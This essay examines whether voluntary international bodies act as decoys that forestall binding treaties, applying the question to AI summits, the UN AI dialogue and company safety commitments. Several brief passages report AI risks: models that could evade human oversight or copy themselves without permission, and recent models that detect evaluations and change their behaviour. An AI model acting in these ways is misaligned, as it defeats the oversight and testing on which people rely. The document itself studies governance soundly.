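The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is one decoy for every three other bodies, so the initial odds that a body is a decoy are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The body under examination is non-binding, which is 1.2 times as common among decoys as among other bodies. Treaty opponents proposed it, which is twice as common among decoys. Multiplying 1/3 by 1.2 and by 2 gives odds of 0.8 to 1. Dividing 0.8 by 1.8, the odds plus one, converts this to a probability of 44%.

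The body is still slightly more likely not to be a decoy, even though it is non-binding and opponents of a treaty designed it. A government then cites it to reject a treaty proposal. This evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the odds that the body is a decoy rise to 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%.

The result depends heavily on how common decoys are assumed to be. With one decoy for every nine other bodies, the same three signs would raise the probability to only about 52%. Two people who interpret every document the same way can therefore still disagree about whether the body is a decoy, because one thinks decoys are rare and the other thinks they are common.

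Multiplying is valid only if the signs are independent both among decoys and among other bodies, meaning that within each group, the presence of one sign doesn't make another more or less likely. Authorship and citation probably don't meet this condition, because a government that proposed a body will tend to mention it when arguing against a treaty, whatever its original intent.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that governments cite 80% of all decoys and 20% of other bodies against a treaty, which gives the ratio of 4. Among bodies that opponents proposed, however, governments cite 90% of decoys and 45% of the rest, a ratio of only 2. This is the correct ratio to use once we know that opponents proposed the body. The odds then rise from 0.8 to 1.6, and the probability is 62% instead of 76%.

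The features of a mandate overlap even more. A body that cannot make rules will usually also lack binding force and the power to demand reports. All three limits can result from a single decision by its founders, so counting them as separate signs would count that decision three times. It is safer to choose the most informative sign from each group of related ones and give the others little or no weight.

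The 76% in the example is the probability that governments use the body as a decoy, not that it has prevented a treaty. If states would have had a one-in-five chance of concluding the treaty without the decoy, the probability that the body is a decoy and has prevented a treaty is about 15%.

### Intent, selection and counterfactuals

Direct proof of intent would have to come from documents such as delegates' instructions or internal memoranda, which governments rarely release while the subject is still in dispute. Even these documents might not reveal a single motive. Canada and the United States agreed to the same paragraph on the forest forum for opposite reasons, and ministries within one government can do the same.

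Behaviour over time is easier to observe. A government that wants a body only to prevent a treaty should take more interest in it when somebody proposes binding rules and less when the proposal goes away, while a government that values the body's work should keep contributing whether or not a treaty is under discussion. The mercury partnership looks more like a first step by this test, because partners continued to supply technical information after governments had agreed to negotiate a convention.

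The choice of cases is another weakness. Dimitrov developed the idea of a decoy from talks that had failed to produce a treaty, and anyone looking for more examples will tend to start with other failures. But if every case ends without a treaty, any feature the cases share will seem to explain the failure. To find out whether a proposal from a treaty's opponents is a real sign of a decoy, researchers need to know how often opponents also propose bodies that later lead to binding rules.

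Including successes such as mercury only partly solves the problem, because well-known failures and well-known successes both leave long records. Bodies that made no difference attract few researchers, and they may be the largest group. The six cases therefore cannot show what share of voluntary bodies are decoys, and the 25% used in the calculation is an assumption, not an estimate.

The hardest problem is working out what would have happened without the body. Martin and Simmons (1998), in *Theories and Empirical Studies of International Institutions*, recommend treating institutions both as strategic choices by states and as constraints on those states afterwards. A weak body and a missing treaty may go together because the body weakened support for the treaty, or because the same reluctant states chose the body and refused the treaty. A simple comparison of subjects with and without weak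 bodies cannot separate these explanations.

Cases in which the body stayed the same while something else changed are more informative. The mercury partnership existed both before and after the United States changed its position in 2009, so it cannot have made a treaty impossible. With cluster munitions, by contrast, the governments that wanted a ban changed the forum and soon had a treaty. Forests offer no comparable change to study, which is one reason the charge against the forum remains hard to settle.

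### What is lost when a treaty is forestalled

Forestalling a treaty does harm only if the treaty would have achieved something. The most ambitious study of whether treaties work appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2022. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties, according to lead researcher Steven Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, his co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*. The combined analysis covered 53 treaties.

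Treaties on trade and finance generally made measurable progress towards their aims. The team found no such effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, add that some treaties may have done harm. Studies have linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour, possibly because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

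The same study found that, outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was associated with larger treaty effects. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. If this is right, a duty to report may show that governments are committing themselves, but not that the commitment will change much.

If these findings are correct, a decoy can do much less harm than it might seem. Most of the treaties that advocates have sought on forests, company conduct or weapons would have had little enforcement, and Poirier and Hoffman think such treaties are unlikely to be worth the effort.

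That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. The finding on enforcement rests on very few examples. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that only two of the five environmental treaties in the review had enforcement mechanisms, and none of 28 others did. Failing to detect an effect also doesn't show that there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough. An average across five environmental treaties is little help in predicting how the next one will perform. *Lessons for COP30*, which is otherwise pessimistic about environmental agreements, credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide.

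Studies may also miss some of a treaty's benefit if they start measuring too late. The reviewed studies found the largest effects when they measured from signing, much smaller ones from ratification and none from entry into force. Baccini and Urpelainen (2014), in *Before Ratification*, had already argued that governments often change their policies before they ratify, so studies that only look at what happens afterwards underestimate treaties' effects. They found that developing countries adopted car emission standards between signing and ratifying trade agreements with richer countries. The same may not be true of a convention on forests or weapons.

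Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than its later legal force does. If so, an empty forum where delegates never discuss a real obligation would miss most of a treaty's benefit. But a voluntary agreement that governments negotiate seriously might provide a good part of it, so the loss from not having a treaty would be smaller. The review covered only treaties, so it cannot show how much smaller.

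## The AI summits and the UN dialogue on AI

Governments discuss the risks of civilian AI mainly at a series of summits that began in Britain in November 2023 and at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in July 2026. Neither forum can impose obligations on states or companies, but the case for calling either a decoy is weak. The United States, the most powerful opponent of binding international rules on AI, rejects them openly and so doesn't need a decoy. The detailed proposals for a treaty on frontier AI have come from researchers, so governments have had little to deflect.

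### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Host | Signatories of the main texts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | France | 61 | Did not sign | Signed |
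| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 91 countries and international organisations | Signed | Signed |

At the first summit, governments recognised in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to study these risks together, to support a network of research on frontier AI safety, and to meet again in 2024. Each government would write its own policies, which could differ. The declaration mentions common principles and codes of conduct as subjects for cooperation, but not a treaty.

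The Seoul summit produced three texts, collected in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders signed a declaration and a statement on cooperation in safety science, and ministers from a larger group of countries signed a third text. The ministers went further than the Bletchley participants by naming capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight, for example by replicating without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. Such thresholds would help anyone drafting a treaty, who would have to specify which models it covers.

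France widened the agenda to subjects such as culture and the future of work. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the 61 signatories, including China and India, wanted AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The British government said it could not agree to every part of the text, but did not say which parts it objected to.

The New Delhi declaration is explicitly voluntary and non-binding. It deals largely with access to AI, skills and energy, according to *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. In the official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the signatories promise to foster a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty".

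The summit series has no founding text, so there is no mandate to examine. A host may propose treaty negotiations but is not required to. The summits are not an empty institution in the strict sense, because participants have made some voluntary policy there and could make more. The Bletchley and Seoul texts set no date for deciding on binding rules, but neither did the Copenhagen Accord.

The summits don't appear to have begun as a decoy. When Britain called the first one, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, was already negotiating a binding convention on AI. Britain and the United States both signed that convention in September 2024. They probably wouldn't have signed it if they had meant the summits to replace a treaty.

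The change of subject is more troubling. In Seoul, ministers discussed when a model becomes too dangerous, while the New Delhi declaration is mostly about spreading the technology. Governments may have abandoned the harder question, but each host sets its own agenda, and India had good reasons of its own to emphasise access. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the move away from safety but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic.

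### The International AI Safety Report

The best defence of the summits is that they produced shared evidence and new institutions before any treaty on frontier AI was possible. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) make this case in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written shortly before the Paris meeting. They credit the first two summits with the first international declaration on advanced AI safety, voluntary commitments from leading companies, national AI safety institutes and an international scientific report.

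The report now called the International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit six months later, the first full edition came out before the Paris summit, and another followed in 2026. The experts who write it summarise research on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong, but they don't recommend policies. They sort the risks into misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as labour market disruption.

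Some lawmakers have used this work. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion among policy experts in July 2026. It describes the incident-reporting provisions of SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, as drawing partly on the international report. Participants also said that the report's three categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law. This is modest evidence that the summits were a first step towards domestic law, though not towards a treaty. It is modest because the participants spoke anonymously and because lawmakers can borrow a list of risks without restricting anything.

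Velasco and colleagues are not neutral judges. They include Bengio and two employees of Google DeepMind, and organisers of earlier summits contributed to the workshop behind the memo. Another co-author, Duncan Snidal, helped devise the scale for grading soft and hard law, on which the summit declarations would score low. The memo's recommendations would not have raised their score much, since they concern matters such as how to choose hosts and how often to meet. Its central recommendation was that the series keep its focus on the most advanced AI, but the agenda in New Delhi was much broader.

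The argument from shared evidence has some historical support, since UNEP's mercury assessment helped treaty advocates. But evidence doesn't guarantee a treaty, because forest diplomats also had plenty of reports and still didn't agree on a binding one.

Speed is a stronger point in the summits' favour. The UN decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, and the panel presented its first report 22 months later, in July 2026. A small group of governments working informally got an interim report in about a quarter of that time. The UN gave every member state a part in setting up its panel, which the summits did not, but frontier AI changed a great deal while diplomats negotiated the panel's terms.

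### What the UN bodies may decide

An expert group appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the UN bodies. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the American research institute CSIS, the experts wanted a regular policy dialogue that would work towards a multilateral framework. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, world leaders agreed to create a scientific panel and a dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details. Unlike the UN Forum on Forests, the panel and the Dialogue were not proposed by opponents of a treaty.

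*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and must write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Neither the panel nor the UN dialogue on AI may cover military AI. Their staff support comes from existing UN resources, and the Assembly encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute.

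The Dialogue is a platform "to discuss international cooperation" and share lessons. It meets for at most two days a year, and two ambassadors write a summary that other governments do not negotiate. It is close to empty by Dimitrov's test, because its annual meetings do not adopt policy and it cannot fund or carry out any.

The one exception is that the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". The results will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. They could use the review to ask for something stronger, but the resolution does not require them to consider a treaty.

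This exception developed across the drafts. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (February 2025) already assumed that the Dialogue would have "non-binding outputs".

| Text, all 2025 | What governments would produce before or during the review |
|---|---|
| Early June draft | A chapter on AI governance in the review |
| Later June draft | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance, after consultations |
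| 17 July draft | A declaration, after "intergovernmental negotiations" |
| Adopted text, August | "Common understandings", after "intergovernmental consultations" |

The first of three United Nations drafts entitled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) contains the chapter, and the next draft contains the resolution. The declaration in the July draft was the most formal version, because it would have come out of negotiations and other organisations could have endorsed it too. Somebody had the words "negotiations" and "declaration" removed between July and August.

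Deletions like these are among the better signs of a decoy, and American and Russian diplomats fought over the same word in other talks. The evidence is weaker here because the published drafts do not identify who wanted the change, and the United States was not the only unhappy government. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), a campaign group, the G77 and China said in June that they could not support the draft. They wanted the new bodies to prioritize helping developing countries. The change also did not remove a route to binding rules, since a declaration would have been voluntary too. The final text still asks governments to agree on something, which the early June draft did not clearly do.

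American diplomats let the resolution pass. That same morning, they demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Since they were evidently willing to stand alone over small matters, their silence on AI suggests they considered the new bodies harmless, or at least not worth a public fight that day.

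### The first Dialogue, July 2026

More than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Delegations from 163 countries took part. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported that Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two co-chairs, had said the meeting should "spark AI's San Francisco moment". Governments signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945.

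The outcome was much more modest. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four "areas of emerging convergence" that the co-chairs found. Participants broadly agreed that AI holds promise but carries risks, that poorer countries need more computing power and skills, that governments must protect human rights and children, and that nobody can govern AI alone. None of the four mentions a binding rule or a limit on what companies may build.

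The Scientific Panel presented its first report at the meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while methods for controlling the agents lag behind. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chair the Panel, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence, and their mandate excluded recommendations anyway.

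Before the Dialogue, organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions, which give more useful evidence of what governments want. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and institutions. Most other groups, such as companies, researchers and campaigners, put safety first. Calls for strict rules on frontier AI seem to come more from outside governments than from within them. In the forest talks, by contrast, Canada and the EU led a group of governments that demanded a treaty.

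Even the EU, which has its own binding AI law, did not ask for an international one in Geneva. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU's representative said success would mean greater clarity about opportunities and challenges, and a willingness to keep working together. He warned against a "race to the bottom" but proposed no common rules to prevent it.

At a side event, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, called for a path towards an AI governance agency. Jorge Cancio, a Swiss official, asked at the same event for realistic expectations of the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027. He recommended tangible results and small, steady steps, according to a participant's notes (Richardson 2026, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*).

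The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, who will also run the consultations on common understandings. Experts in the July discussion noted that the Dialogue has a mandate for only this one further meeting. A forum that may close after two meetings would be a poor long-term substitute for a treaty. If governments renew it with the same limits and argue that its existence makes negotiations unnecessary, the case for calling it a decoy will be much stronger.

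### Why the United States signed in New Delhi

American policy towards these forums looks contradictory. According to the official text of his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios told the New Delhi meeting, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He advised other countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. The United States then endorsed the summit's declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* considers this noteworthy because the United States had refused to sign the one in Paris.

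The contradiction is smaller than it looks because the New Delhi declaration creates no authority over anyone, and its signatories promise to respect national sovereignty. Its emphasis on spreading AI also suited Kratsios, who used the speech to promote a programme for exporting American AI and to announce new finance for developing countries that buy it. Endorsing the text also pleased an important host.

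Dimitrov's norm of multilateralism, under which governments join because staying out looks bad, does not explain well why the United States signed in New Delhi. The United States had not signed in Paris a year earlier, and it declined to sign the declaration on military AI in A Coruña in the same month as the New Delhi summit, so it seems to decide on each text separately.

Kratsios objected to international control as such, which he said could lead to bureaucracy and even tyranny. He did not argue that the summits made a treaty unnecessary. He also criticised the UN Dialogue by name for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". A government that wanted to use the Dialogue to forestall a treaty would be unlikely to attack it before it had met. Kratsios had also rejected global governance of AI in September 2025, when he spoke at the UN Security Council the day before the UN formally launched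 the Dialogue. The adviser Washington sent to the Geneva meeting spoke about adopting AI and treating industry as a partner.

The Biden administration had earlier come closer to the language of a decoy, by citing existing UN agencies as a reason to delay new bodies. In April 2024 it gave other delegations a confidential paper on the UN's plans for AI, which Lynch obtained and reported in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (2024). The paper called proposals for new panels, funds and mechanisms "premature", arguing that nobody had yet shown what existing UN agencies could not do. The agriculture agency could deal with AI and food, for example, and the weather agency with AI and forecasting.

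This has the same form as the argument Dimitrov described, that existing bodies make a new one unnecessary. But Guterres's experts had proposed a scientific panel, an annual contact group and a $10 billion fund, none of which would have bound anyone. The paper also relied on long-established UN agencies that were not founded to prevent an AI treaty. Within five months the same administration had accepted the Panel and the Dialogue. It had also signed the Council of Europe's convention, so although it was sceptical of new UN bodies, it did not oppose all binding rules on AI.

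### Who would need a decoy?

A decoy is most useful to a government that does not want binding rules but cannot say so openly, whereas the present American government regularly says that it does not want them. Its policy partly tests the argument from the Barcelona climate talks that failing openly puts more pressure on governments, since nobody can think that Washington is quietly working towards a treaty. So far the results are not encouraging for treaty advocates. The EU did not respond by calling for a treaty in Geneva, and China responded with an organisation of its own.

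China is a more plausible candidate. It presents itself as the champion of global AI governance and wants the UN to be the main channel for it. Binding limits on frontier AI would restrict Chinese companies as well as American ones, and China would find it awkward to oppose such limits after years of asking for global governance. In the 2024 talks on the Global Digital Compact, a Chinese diplomat said the process should be "based on consensus", which would give China a veto. CSIS attributes China's support for the UN mainly to a desire to weaken American leadership and win influence among developing countries. At the Dialogue, China's ambassador spoke about unequal access to AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026).

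These motives are consistent with both using the Dialogue as a decoy and sincerely supporting it. If a Chinese delegate responded to a proposal for limits on frontier AI by pointing to the Dialogue, China would be repeating what it did in the climate and mercury talks. This situation has hardly come up, because treaty proposals have come mostly from private citizens.

Governments without a frontier AI company may use these forums as a substitute for binding law at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rules of 19 such countries and the EU for provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the 19 countries legally required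 the developer of a general-purpose model to have it evaluated.

A minister in one of these countries could point to a summit declaration when voters ask what the government is doing about AI, much as some states can point to the Paris Agreement. A more innocent explanation is that these governments have little power over companies based in California or China, so many have preferred to regulate how people use AI in their own countries.

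All these judgements are uncertain because governments have not proposed treaties. The summits and the Dialogue may have nothing to deflect, or they may work so well as decoys that no government thinks of proposing a treaty. The second reading is hard to disprove, but American opposition is a simpler explanation. Few governments would put effort into drafting limits on frontier AI when the country with most of the computing power has promised to reject them.

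### The Council of Europe convention

One binding treaty on civilian AI already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. States that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess its risks, and give people ways to complain.

The convention would do little to control frontier AI. It fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state may choose how to deal with other private companies. It excludes national defence and most research and development, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It does not list forbidden capabilities or require that models be tested before release.

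The convention's membership is also limited. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate it. Schwab and colleagues point out that five of these were Latin American and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final. Even if every negotiating state joined, the convention would leave out China, which did not take part and is one of the two countries that build the most capable models. The other, the United States, now rejects global governance.

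A government could one day cite this convention as proof that the world already has an AI treaty, just as governments could have cited the protocol on cluster munitions if it had not been rejected. The risk is probably smaller here, because the convention's subject is human rights and its drafters never presented it as an answer to catastrophic risk.

### Red lines and limits on computing power

Campaigners have asked for narrower prohibitions, which they call red lines. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on them by the end of 2026. A red line might forbid a use, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, or a capability, such as a model's ability to copy itself without permission. Guterres's expert group also wanted red lines, but only for military AI, and suggested leaving them to the Geneva weapons talks.

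National laws offer little to build on for the second kind. Schwab and colleagues found that existing prohibitions address how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on misuse usually takes effect only after someone has misused a model. Schwab and colleagues recommend that countries close the gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement on forbidden capabilities. As with corporate due diligence, national parliaments could create binding rules while diplomats are still negotiating, though here most of the companies are outside those parliaments' reach.

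Researchers have designed treaties that would limit AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists several of these proposals and examines when the limits should end. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. They would raise the cap in steps as AI became safer to develop.

Deciding when that has happened is difficult. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies could prepare to race once it arrived. An expert panel could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might disagree with its verdict and would dislike depending on it. Finke looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, but none of these treaties specified conditions that would end the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed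 initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. He suggests that a party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

He also assumes, pessimistically, that the parties could not shut down one another's data centres and so would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation is a weak incentive if Poirier and Hoffman are right that treaties outside trade and finance need enforcement to work. Other researchers have suggested technical controls that would let the parties stop a violator's AI development, but governments would first have to agree to install them.

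These papers help in judging whether a decoy could have prevented a treaty, because they show that one is conceivable, but they do not show that one was achievable. Unlike the proposed conventions on forests and mercury, the treaties that Finke describes have no group of governments supporting them.

### China's organisation and talks with Washington

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it a year later. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Founding an organisation is a more formal step than any summit declaration, but China describes the organisation's purpose as helping countries develop and use AI, not restricting what companies may build.

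Some experts in the July discussion called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed. Most of these experts probably came from countries competing with China, and a new organisation deserves some time. Once it has published its rules, readers can apply the signs from earlier cases: whether members may adopt standards, whether those standards can become binding, and whether China mentions the organisation when somebody proposes limits on frontier AI.

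The same experts doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems. Their examples were incidents involving openly available models and the reporting of risks to the financial system. The two governments held talks on AI later in 2026, but neither announced treaty negotiations. The two countries control about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the Scientific Panel's figures, so a cap that both accepted would cover most frontier development even if no other country signed.

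## Voluntary AI commitments and the G7 code

Since 2023, AI companies have promised governments that they will test their most capable models, guard them against theft and report what they find. No treaty limits frontier AI, so these promises matter more than voluntary codes usually do. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) describes them as the governance mechanism now operating for the most capable systems, and as the most weakly designed of the six arrangements he compares. Governments have at least once presented a voluntary code as an alternative to binding law, but the EU and California have since turned several of the promises into legal duties.

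### Five sets of promises

| Text | Who wrote it | What companies promise | Who checks | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biden administration and the companies | Test models, protect them from theft, share information, label AI content | Nobody | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 governments | Eleven actions on risk, security and transparency | Nobody, though the OECD publishes companies' own reports | None |
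| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments and the companies | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that are too dangerous | Nobody | None |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Indian government and participating organisations | Share evidence on how people use AI, test models in more languages | Nobody named | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, with help from Jensen Huang and US officials | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor that each company chooses | None |

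Seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the first commitments in July 2023. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024. Reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

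The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built one had promised very little. The September version instead covered models more powerful than each company's own best one.

The G7 governments published their code in October 2023, after talks they launched at a summit in Hiroshima. Much of it repeats the White House list, but it adds work on technical standards and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. Each government may apply it in its own way.

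As written, the Seoul commitments are the most demanding of the five. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later; several of the twenty are from China. Each promised to publish a framework that sets thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

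The New Delhi commitments hardly deal with dangerous models. The participants promised to gather evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, and to develop ways of testing models in under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). These aims are useful, but it is hard to see what would count as breaking the promises.

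The September 2026 accord is unusual because one of the companies it covers wrote most of it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before, where Meta's Mark Zuckerberg talked with House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

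Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. A company must monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor also assesses it, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports. The auditor requirement goes further than the 2023 commitments, but the auditor reports to the company's board rather than to a regulator. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

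Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise, because the company may have deceived its customers. But Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

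### How well companies have kept their promises

The most thorough study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the 2023 White House commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each worded as closely as possible to the original text, and scored each of the 16 companies on them. A company scored 1 on an indicator if material it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

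The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. They are also among the richest companies on the list and have the most to publish about frontier models, so membership itself may have made little difference.

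Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, which only partly overlaps with compliance. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, so a company may have kept its other promises without saying so. It might also have good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the zeros are less damning because several signatories mostly do not build their own models and have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that they have been kept.

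The study also has no baseline. Many of these companies were testing their models before July 2023 and might have published the same documents without any commitments. OpenAI's score of 83% therefore doesn't show that the White House commitments changed what the company did.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Later that year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. The count does not show whether the 12 companies followed their frameworks.

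In March 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of its safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises by doing so. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and the parliamentarians had no remedy except publicity.

### What a reader can check in a report to the OECD

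The G7 code is the only one of the five with a regular reporting system. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire on how companies apply the code, and it publishes their answers. The first 20 reports appeared that April, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Japan had championed the code, and Japanese companies were well represented.

Companies decide whether to answer the OECD's questions, just as governments decided whether to report to the Commission on Sustainable Development. The companies' reports are easier to compare than the governments' were, because they all answer the same questions. But the OECD does not verify the answers.

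How much a reader can verify depends on the question. If a developer reports that outside experts tested whether its latest model could help with biological weapons, a reader can check whether the documents published with the model describe the test and name the experts, then ask the experts what access they had and whether they were free to publish. If the developer reports that it labels AI-generated images, anyone with the right software can make an image and look for the label.

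Readers have to take other answers on trust. A developer may write that only a few employees can reach the weights of its models, or that senior managers review serious risks before a release. Readers have no access to the company's computers or minutes, so they cannot tell a false answer from a true one. The promises that matter most for preventing a catastrophe tend to fall into this group, for which Wang and colleagues also found the least public evidence.

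An outside auditor could fill some of this gap by inspecting what the public can't see. Auditing the models themselves would help less because, as Rost notes, recent ones can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. He argues that disclosure works well against company secrecy but poorly against models that behave differently under test. His ratings are one analyst's judgement, but this problem with testing applies to mandatory audits as well as voluntary ones.

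### The argument that ethics codes avert regulation

In 2018, before any of these five texts existed, the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner argued that many companies took up ethics as an alternative to regulation. A code lets a company appear responsible while it keeps control over the code's content and whether anyone enforces it. Wagner proposed conditions under which a code could be taken seriously, such as independent oversight and a clear statement of how it relates to existing law.

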